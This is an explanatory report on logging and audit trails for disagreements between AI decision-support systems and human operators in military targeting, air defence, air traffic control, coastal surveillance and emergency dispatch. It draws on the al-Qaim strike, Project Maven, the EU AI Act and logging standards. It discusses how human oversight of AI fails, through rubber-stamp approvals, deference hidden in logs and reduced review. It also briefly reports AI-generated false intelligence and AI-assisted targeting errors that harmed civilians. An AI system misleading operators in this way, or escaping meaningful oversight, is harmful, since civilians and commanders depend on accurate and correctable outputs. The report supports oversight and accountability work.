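# Logging and audit trails for disagreements between AI systems and human operators in command settings

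## What an audit trail is for when a person commands and a machine advises

An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets a third party reconstruct a decision. An organisation keeps it under rules on integrity, access and retention. In military operations rooms, air traffic control, coastal surveillance and emergency dispatch, more and more decisions involve both software that interprets the situation and a person who keeps the authority to act. An interpretation is a view of what an object is, what it is doing, what will happen next and how sure one can be. The system and the person disagree when their interpretations differ enough to matter for the action, and the audit trail then has to record both interpretations.

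### The strike at al-Qaim

On 2 February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with more than 125 precision munitions in about half an hour, in retaliation for an attack that had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to narrow down the targets (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision (software that finds and labels objects in images) to satellite pictures and other data. Moore said that Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step that involved AI.

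One of the strikes hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military was slow to acknowledge this. In a December 2024 report it admitted two civilian deaths but, as Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* points out, did not say whether they had happened in Iraq or Syria. A letter of condolence to al-Rawi's brother followed in January 2025.

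Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), two accounts of a joint investigation, report Central Command's response when asked whether AI was the source of the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, the forecast of harm to people and property around a target.

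The two answers are compatible, although they look contradictory and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts, treats them as contradictory. This is worse than a contradiction, because investigators who never ask which software proposed a target will find no indication of AI, whether or not it was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and reports that they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target, so the first answer gives very little information about whether AI was involved. Moore's figure of 85 matches Central Command's own count of targets for that night, which suggests that she meant the whole operation, but a remark about the operation does not establish how analysts selected one car.

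Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answers imply the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the provenance of the intelligence behind them (its recorded origin and the steps that changed it). That may go further than the evidence. The records could exist in a system that the civilian harm investigators did not search, or under a classification that kept them out of a reply to journalists. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still secret. Which explanation is correct makes no difference to al-Rawi's family, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to repair the system, because records that nobody kept, nobody linked or nobody may open need different repairs.

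Because of this gap, outsiders cannot tell what went wrong. The software may have mislabelled the car. It may have labelled the car correctly, but an analyst misjudged what the label meant. The software and the analyst may both have been right, but the estimate of who stood nearby was wrong. Or every step may have gone as intended, and a young man who had heard noise overhead stepped out of his front door at the wrong moment. The first error would call for retraining the model, the second for retraining people, and the third for better estimates of who is nearby. In the last case, a software review may not offer any remedy. US officials have told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in some conditions, but without a record, no one can tell whether those conditions held over western Iraq that night.

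The gap also hurts people who may have done their work well. If analysts vetted the target carefully, the public has only their employer's word for it, and if AI played no part, Central Command cannot show that either. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions", when members of Congress were asking whether AI had contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Testing whether such a broad assurance is true would require a record of particular decisions.

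### Systems that advise

Maven is what militaries call a decision support system, software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often find it hard to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also question the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many reported uses it seems to have weakened it.

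Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems shape a decision before the human enters it, by determining which objects appear on the list, in what order and with what confidence. Something similar happened at Barisha in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. By Shabibi's account, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, whose claim of harm the US military rejected. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book on the programme. Detecting a vehicle does not establish that the people in it are hostile, and a usable record would show whether a person or a machine made that judgement.

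The settings differ in what the system interprets:

- In targeting, it labels objects in imagery and ranks them as possible military targets.
- In air defence, it sorts radar tracks into aircraft, missiles and clutter, and estimates which of them pose a threat.
- In air traffic control, it predicts from tracks and flight plans whether two aircraft will come too close.
- In coastal surveillance, it infers from radar, cameras and ships' own broadcasts what a vessel is and whether it is fishing, smuggling or in trouble.
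- In emergency dispatch, it infers from a caller's words what is wrong and how urgent it is.

A controller or dispatcher usually works with the system's output and acts on it personally, but in targeting, the operator works with the output and the commander has authority over the action. A record that doesn't separate these two roles can't show whether an operator's doubts reached the commander.

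### Log, audit trail, explanation

People use the terms "log", "audit trail" and "on-screen explanation" loosely, but they mean different things. A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes automatically. An audit trail links those events to each other and to the human's part in the decision. An on-screen explanation is a statement of reasons that the software shows the operator while the decision is still open.

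A scenario from Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrates the differences. Analysts ask a system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station. The system returns a new plan with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates the damage estimate. The analyst, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh the risk of the target escaping against the greater danger to civilians.

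A log of this episode would hold perhaps half a dozen timestamped lines: list generated, target selected, options generated, options regenerated, strike approved. Even if every line were accurate, a reader would not learn why the analyst chose that target, what the lawyer advised, or whether anyone looked at the second damage estimate. The explanation consists of the confidence level, the sources and the note about the blast radius. It helped the analyst at the time, but unless it is stored, it disappears when the screen refreshes, and a later version of the software might produce a different one. It also may not have described what actually drove the ranking. The audit trail would keep the log lines and the explanation as displayed, and link them to the data behind the list, the software version, the objections people raised and the name of whoever approved the strike.

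Audit trails tend to fail where records have to be joined. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has used AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, its then director said in 2025. A label like that would have been enough to settle the question about al-Rawi, but only if it had stayed with the product when the product was added to the file on each strike.

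### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose a coastal surveillance system classifies a small boat as a smuggler and the operator thinks it is a fishing boat. The disagreement can end in four ways.

- The system is right. A patrol boards the boat and finds contraband.
- The operator is right. The patrol finds nets and fish.
- Both are wrong. The boat carries neither fish nor contraband but people whose engine has failed, and who need rescue.
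- Nobody ever finds out. The boat leaves the area before anyone reaches it.

What the operator does is separate from who is right. An operator overrides the system by acting against its recommendation, here by sending no patrol. An operator defers by following the recommendation despite disagreeing with it, here by sending the patrol while still expecting fish. Either choice can turn out well or badly, and a bad result does not show that the choice was unreasonable given what the operator knew.

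The operator's action also affects whether the disagreement is ever settled. If the operator sends no patrol, nobody inspects the boat, and the override will probably stay in the fourth group permanently. In air traffic control, following the advice can also leave the question open, because a controller who doubts a collision warning but turns the aircraft anyway has removed the event that would have shown whether the warning was sound. Any later tally of who was right therefore rests on a biased sample, and a reviewer who leaves out the unsettled cases will misjudge both the system and the staff.

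The facts can be hard to establish even after a strike. Airwars found that most local sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one post listed him among a militia brigade's dead, so the group counted him only in its upper estimate of civilian casualties. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. An audit trail needs to let people add an outcome months later, or revise one already recorded.

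Even a thin log reveals an override, because it contains both the recommendation and the action that departs from it. When an operator defers, the recommendation and the action match, as they do when the operator agrees wholeheartedly or has not looked. Airwars cites an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender and described his own contribution as "a stamp of approval". In a log, his approvals would look like those of a colleague who had studied every file, or of one who had serious doubts and kept quiet. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September 2026 congressional hearing at which witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Investigators can identify deference afterwards only if the operator's own interpretation was recorded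 at the time.

### Why disagreements deserve the fuller record

The geospatial agency's director put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can write out reasons for every decision at that pace. If a rule required a written rationale each time, people would write boilerplate or ignore the rule.

Disagreements are a sensible place to focus logging effort, partly because when two interpretations are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. Each disagreement therefore marks an error, though it does not show whose. When the person and the machine agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. Disagreements are also when the human safeguard either works or fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes error detection as spotting inadequate behaviour in a system and deciding whether to override it. How well this works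 depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can detect them, and whether the available interventions have any effect. A log of disagreements is relevant to all three. It may also show that operators noticed errors but had no practical means of acting on them. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

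A possible example reached Congress in 2026, when three senators wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence about an American interdiction. It had been called off after allegedly false, AI-generated information entered the intelligence that a special operations command distributed. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. If the reports are right, somebody's doubt may have prevented a serious incident, and it would be very useful to know what raised that doubt and how late it arose.

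The worst errors may be the ones that the system and the operator share, and a record kept only when they disagree would miss them. Nothing in Central Command's published answers suggests that any analyst disagreed with Maven about the car in al-Qaim. Commands should therefore keep a basic log of everything, detailed enough to establish whether AI was involved and which version and data it used. That log alone would have made Central Command's second answer unnecessary. They should add a fuller record when the system and the operator disagree.

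### What a reviewer will ask

Anyone who examines a disputed decision, whether a safety investigator, a military lawyer or a parliamentary committee, will ask much the same questions. The strike at al-Qaim shows that public statements can answer few of them.

| Question | What public statements offer on al-Qaim |
|---|---|
| What did the system conclude? | Nothing; Central Command cannot say whether AI was involved |
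| From what data? | Moore's general mention of satellite imagery and other sources |
| What did the operator see, and when? | Nothing |
| What did the operator think? | A finding that the vetting contained no errors, without the analysts' reasons |
| Who decided? | No name or post |
| How much time was there? | About half an hour for the whole operation; no figure for this target |
| What turned out to be true? | The US accepts that it killed al-Rawi by mistake, but has not explained what the car was |

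The Maven platform at Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A reviewer needs to know which of those sources fed the disputed label and how old the data from each was at the time.

What the operator saw can also differ from what the system held, since a warning may sit behind an unopened tab or appear a minute after the decision. The operator's own view is the only item on the list that a machine cannot recover later. Once people know how an event ended, they remember having been more certain, or more doubtful, than they were, so their view must be recorded and timestamped before the outcome.

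## What the law and the standards require to be recorded

Almost no rule requires an organisation to record what an operator thought when disagreeing with an AI system. The most detailed logging duties are in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, but they concern the system's behaviour, and the Act excludes military use. Armed forces work under a looser mix of internal policy, records law and the law of armed conflict.

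### The AI Act's logging articles

The logging duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes software that assesses emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, fire crews and ambulances. It also includes systems that border authorities use to detect or identify people, which would cover some coastal surveillance, though perhaps not a program that only classifies boats. Air traffic control is not on the list. The EU governs aviation safety through a separate regulation, which the AI Act amended so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components.

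Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Except in one special case, it specifies the purposes the logs must serve rather than the events to record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from a German engineering association, summarises these purposes. The logs must capture events that could point to emerging risks or to a significant modification of the system. They must also let the provider (the company that supplies the system) assess its performance after sale and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

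Suppose a dispatch system rates a call as low priority and the dispatcher sends an ambulance anyway. The call data and the rating are plainly relevant events. The override probably is too, because repeated overrides on similar calls would suggest that the system was missing something, and post-sale monitoring is meant to detect such problems. But the Act leaves considerable room for judgement about which events are relevant, and a provider that logged the override would not have to log the dispatcher's reason for it.

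Remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database, is a special case. According to VDE, the logs for these systems must at least record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

The last item is the only one in Article 12 that concerns a person's part in the decision. It refers to Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. If the first reviewer confirms a match and the second thinks the face belongs to somebody else, no one may act on the match, and the log must identify both reviewers. It does not have to show which reviewer rejected the match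 or why.

The rest of Article 14, on human oversight in general, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse that output. Operators must therefore be able to disagree with the system, and Article 12 requires a log, but neither article requires operators to record their reasons when they disagree.

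Compliance specialists also seem to read the two articles separately. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in companies' answers to AI Act questionnaires, and reports a test of it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. The mandatory log fields it lists are the system's ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. Separate oversight checks cover whether the operator can disregard, override and reverse the output in the time available. A company could pass all of these checks without recording why any operator rejected an output. This is the researchers' own reading of the Act, and regulators may read it differently, but a provider's compliance team would probably read it similarly.

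### How long, from when, and for whom

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A dispatch centre might therefore hold the console logs while its supplier holds the server logs, and neither article requires them to link the two.

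The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for disputed decisions. The American military took about ten months to acknowledge that its February 2024 strikes had killed civilians. If the Act had applied to those strikes, an organisation that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them in August, four months before the admission.

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed obligations. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The recitals of the Omnibus give the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the change. The Commission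 had proposed to tie the start to its own confirmation that the standards were available, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

The Act's logging duties do not apply in most operations rooms, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a surveillance product shared by a navy and a civilian border agency can come under the Act through its civilian use, and the navy may get better logs as a result.

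### The two logging standards

Many companies will probably meet Article 12 by following a standard. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for all types of AI system. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that it supplies the technical specification, while the European standard EN 18229-1 connects that specification to the AI Act's logging duty. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming they have met the corresponding duty.

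Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 has probably been published since, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, cites it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, without a draft label. However, an undated catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft. EN 18229-1 is further behind. National standards bodies received it for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the first duties begin.

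The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards committee CEN, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An audit trail, however, has to let reviewers reconstruct the decision. A dispatch system can function exactly as its provider intended and still rate a heart attack as indigestion. Logs that met this definition would show that the system was working as intended, but not why the dispatcher disagreed with it.

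The draft's examples of events are just as machine-centred: changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. However, a note to the definition of "event" extends it to an expected change that does not occur, so a recommendation that nobody carries out can count as an event. This helps in cases like the earlier coastal example, where an operator who thinks the boat is a fishing boat overrides the system by sending no patrol. Software that logs only actions would not record that override.

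CEN's draft also goes beyond the six-month minimum when a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. It requires keeping logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Death is the clearest example of such harm, so a dispatch centre whose supplier follows the standard should expect to keep some logs for years.

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to the operator. In the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can have five parts:

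- a timestamp
- an identifier for the component or person that produced the entry
- a code for the type of event
- the data itself
- a rating of severity

The draft lists a "user override event" as one of its three examples of an event type. It also allows users and operators to create entries by hand, such as written annotations, and allows free-form material such as screenshots. The three kinds of trigger for logging are ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight.

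For the boat, an entry might contain the time, the number of the operator's console, the override code, the words "patrol recommended, not sent" and a severity of "medium". A reviewer would learn that somebody had acted against the recommendation, but not what the operator took the boat to be. The operator could add an annotation such as "nets visible on deck", but the draft does not require one, and an operator on a busy night shift is unlikely to add it.

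In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "can" marks a possibility, and most of the draft's statements about operators use "can". An important exception is that events "shall" be logged when a controller causes or observes them. The draft's definition of a controller includes an authorised person who exercises control over the system, so an override seems to qualify. However, the organisation selects the relevant events according to risk. The requirement also covers only the event, not the reasoning behind it, and an operator who deferred to the system would not trigger an override entry.

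Most of the information that the standard requires in each entry also concerns software faults. VDE lists error codes, severity, system context, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation, together with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Annex A adds an information model, a worked example of how to structure the data. The annex is informative, so nobody has to adopt it, and a command could add its own fields to the model.

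The draft requires the technical documentation to justify the criteria for logging events and to specify any interaction with human controllers. A coastguard choosing a system can therefore ask why overrides are missing from the log and expect a written answer. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason for contracts to let the operating organisation add events later.

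The operator's side may be covered more fully in the same European series' separate part on human oversight, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as a draft from September 2026. The same working group is drafting both parts and so could close the gap, but the record of a disagreement is relevant to both and could easily be left out of both.

### American military policy

The main American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also applies the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI to weapons. One of these principles is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant staff should understand the technology and that its methods, data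 sources and design documentation should be open to audit.

Traceability in this sense mainly covers how engineers built the system and how it works. An auditor could use it to find out what data trained a target classifier, but it gives no right to a record of what an analyst thought of a particular label. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, a category that poorly fits software like Maven, which finds targets but does not fire on them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that target-selection software should count as a weapon system in its own right, and accepts that this would require a new definition.

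The directive was still in effect in May 2026, when a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. If operators carry that responsibility, they have a strong interest in a record of what they saw and what they doubted, but the policy doesn't guarantee them one.

A month later, on 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

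The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that required agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact uses of AI. An inventory would have given an investigator a list of systems to ask about, though not a record of individual decisions. The civilian harm investigators at Central Command seem to have lacked even such a list.

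The public text of the new memorandum does not require logging. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help a reviewer establish which version was running, if someone recorded it. More detailed rules may exist in documents outsiders cannot see. The White House ordered a classified annex and, separately, a governance policy with reporting requirements for AI in national security systems.

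Targeting doctrine is changing in a way that makes the operator's view harder to record. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its joint targeting publication in April 2026 and has not released the new version. According to Bloomberg, it describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors. Every strike that a human must initiate produces at least a named approval, whereas an operator who monitors with growing doubt but does not intervene may leave no entry.

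### Bills and treaty talks

Congress may also require records. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would set rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". This would be a large improvement on the position at al-Qaim, because a reviewer could find out which data put a car on a list and how the software ranked it. However, Liang describes records of the system's selection and mentions no requirement to record the analyst's selection as well.

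The same bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may matter more for disagreements. A near miss in targeting is often a case in which somebody doubted the system in time. If entries had to explain how each near miss came to light, they would record successful overrides, even though the repository isn't designed for that. They would still omit cases in which an operator doubted the system but deferred to it.

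The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but leaves the details to the department. Liang describes the Senate text's final passage as uncertain.

International law has not added a duty either. States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain kinds of arms. As of early October 2026, the talks have produced no binding instrument, so nobody is obliged under them to make such weapons traceable. A future agreement might cover only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, leaving out systems that advise.

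### Records law and the letters from Congress

The Federal Records Act requires each US federal agency, including the Department of Defense, to make and preserve adequate documentation of its decisions and essential transactions. This duty extends to AI, and the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, has given guidance on how it applies. According to the summary in FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in decision-making, use them in official business or incorporate them into an agency system. Each agency decides for itself when its use of AI meets these conditions.

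Reliance works poorly as a test for disagreements. When an operator defers to the system, its output becomes a record because the operator relied on it. But on a natural reading, an operator who overrides the system has not relied on its output, so an agency could conclude that it need not keep the rejected recommendation. The archive would then lack the recommendations that a reviewer of overrides needs most. The wording about official business should prevent this, since rejecting a targeting recommendation is surely official business, but an agency that wants a clear rule will have to write it.

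A separate statute, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the White House and made official presidential records public property. In 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to President Trump after reports that he had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They argued that the Act covers his prompts and the chatbot's answers. According to FedScoop, they requested a closed briefing by 11 November on retention policies for AI inputs and outputs, supplier contracts, access controls and tools for detecting non-compliance.

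Of the rules considered here, the 1978 Act comes closest to covering a person's reasons, because it requires adequate documentation of the president's deliberations as well as his decisions. Under that wording, a president who rejected an AI system's advice after discussing it with his staff would have to leave some record of the discussion. But the Act does not apply outside the White House. An analyst at Central Command who rejects the same advice is subject to the general duty on federal records, which lists decisions but not deliberations.

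In another letter from Congress, about the Minab strike and the aborted interdiction, Senators Warner, Reed and Coons requested unrestricted access to records for inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* reports that they also criticised the revocation of Memorandum 25 and wanted investigators to determine whether other significant AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed. That last request is hard to satisfy without a record of disagreements. Inspectors can review the file on a strike that killed civilians, but they will have no file on a failure that an operator caught at the console unless somebody recorded it.

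### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds every state's forces, whatever software they use. It has no general rule on logging, but its duty to take precautions is relevant when an AI system and an operator disagree. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts that commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians.

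Under these rules, an operator's doubt can change what the commander has to do. If an analyst reports that the system has probably mislabelled a vehicle, the commander has a new reason to check, and attacking without checking may no longer satisfy the duty to do everything feasible. The protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when it is doubtful whether they are one. These duties are the same whether or not anyone writes the doubt down, but without a written entry it may be impossible to establish later that the analyst spoke up or that the commander heard.

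States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. The lack of a logging rule causes the most trouble here, because investigators start after the event and have to work with whatever records people happened to keep. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to America's most senior military officer, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Investigators can establish what the intelligence was from the system's own logged events, but to judge whether relying on it was reasonable, they also need to know whether anyone in the room doubted it, and why.

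## When to open a disagreement record and what to put in it

A disagreement record is an audit trail entry that gives the system's interpretation, the operator's interpretation, the evidence for each, and the action that followed. The rules let each command decide which disagreements to record and in how much detail. A command will lack cases it needs later if it records too few, but too many records will wear out its operators and fill the archive with entries nobody reads.

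### Kinds of disagreement

The simplest disagreement is over identity, as when the system classifies a boat as a smuggler's and the operator takes it for a fishing boat. The two can also agree on identity but disagree about intent. For example, an air defence system and its operator may both identify a military transport aircraft, but the system classifies its descent as the start of an attack while the operator thinks it is landing at a nearby airfield. In air traffic control, the disagreement is often over a prediction. The software may predict that two aircraft will pass too close, while the controller expects one to turn away at the next waypoint.

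An AI system and its operator can disagree about the recommended action even when they agree on everything else. Suppose a dispatch system and a dispatcher both conclude that a caller has broken a hip. The system recommends sending the nearest ambulance. The dispatcher wants to send one from further away and keep the nearest one free, because it is the last in the district.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. A camera can settle what the boat is, but the ambulance dispute depends on how to weigh this patient against a possible later one, which no sensor can settle. The paper also warns that disagreement need not indicate an error. At least one of two incompatible views of the boat must be wrong, but two ways of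 allocating ambulances may both be defensible. The record should therefore name the kind of disagreement. Otherwise a reviewer is likely to assume that one side made a mistake about the ambulance.

Disagreements over confidence are harder to settle. The system may be 95 per cent sure that a boat is a fishing boat when the operator is only 60 per cent sure. If it turns out to be a fishing boat, both were right, and the outcome is little evidence of whose confidence was better judged. To find out, a reviewer has to look at many contacts that the system rated 95 per cent likely to be fishing boats and check whether about 95 in every 100 were. A single disagreement of this kind rarely needs a long entry, but both confidence levels are worth recording.

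Sometimes the operator sees something that the system has not flagged. No automatic trigger can open a record in this case, because there is no alert to compare with the operator's view. The operator needs a button to mark the moment. Pressing it should save whether the sensor was working, whether it had detected the object, how the software had classified it, and whether a display filter had hidden it. A broken sensor and a filter that hides too much look the same to the operator but need different repairs. The software must also keep detections that fell below its alert threshold for a while, so that they are still available when the operator presses the button.

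The button should add to the automatic log, not replace it, since Driouich and colleagues treat purely manual logging as a compliance gap. The button also depends on the operator noticing something, and there is little evidence on how often operators miss things because a system gives no alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants who then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst could change their answer. Those who received no advice could not, so the experiment could not measure failures to act when no alert comes.

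### Why overrides are a poor trigger

The simplest trigger is an override, which software can detect by comparing the AI's recommendation with the operator's action, without asking the operator anything. But this misses every case where the operator disagrees but follows the recommendation anyway, because the log looks the same as if they had agreed.

The rules of at least one published format create this gap. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a single record for information that machine learning tools, rule engines and governance software usually log separately. Every record must state whether a human overrode the system. If so, it must also contain the system's original output, the human's replacement and the time of the override; otherwise, these three fields must be absent. An operator who thinks the boat is a fishing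 boat but sends the patrol anyway therefore leaves the same record as one who agrees with the system.

A command could work around this without breaking the rules. The schema has a separate type of record for human decisions. Each of these records must name the person and give their reasons, whether or not anyone overrode the system. The operator could enter their interpretation in one of these records and link it to the record of the system's output. A reviewer would then find both views even when the action matched the recommendation.

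Other designs also record a reluctant approval the same way as an enthusiastic one. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, keep human approvals, overrides and corrections in decision journals. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a "difference log" that pairs the system's proposals with the human's approvals or edits. This may be tolerable for software agents that draft emails, but *Guarded Commits* also allows the log to be a basis for reducing human review. A command that did this might mistake a long run of approvals for agreement and remove the human check when its operators had in fact stopped checking. The paper cautions that disagreement is not a measure of correctness, and the same is true of agreement.

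Kahn and colleagues' results give some idea of what a log of final actions would miss. In the easier trials, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Some of these people were probably persuaded, rather than deferring despite a private doubt. In either case the final answer matched the advice, so the researchers could see the change only because they had stored the first answer.

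Overrides also include minor changes. An operator who accepts a recommended patrol but sends it by a different route has edited the recommendation without disputing it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a format for recording work shared between people and software agents, has a flag that shows whether the human refined the decision or substituted a different one. Frequent refinements suggest that the system reaches the right decision in the wrong way, while frequent substitutions suggest that its judgement is poor. A substituted decision needs a disagreement record, but a refinement needs only a line in the log.

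### A worked example

A better trigger compares the two interpretations directly. In a hypothetical example, a coastal surveillance system and its operator each rate how likely a contact is to be an attack craft, a fishing boat or something else.

| | Attack craft | Fishing boat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Operator | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Absolute difference | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

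The total variation distance measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here the distance is (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.55. The formula halves the sum because any probability taken from one category reappears in another and would otherwise be counted twice. The distance ranges from 0, when the two sets of ratings are identical, to 1, when they have no possibility in common. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) uses the same measure, case by case, to compare a model's probabilities with the spread of judgements among several people. If the command opens a record whenever the distance exceeds 0.30, it would open one for this contact.

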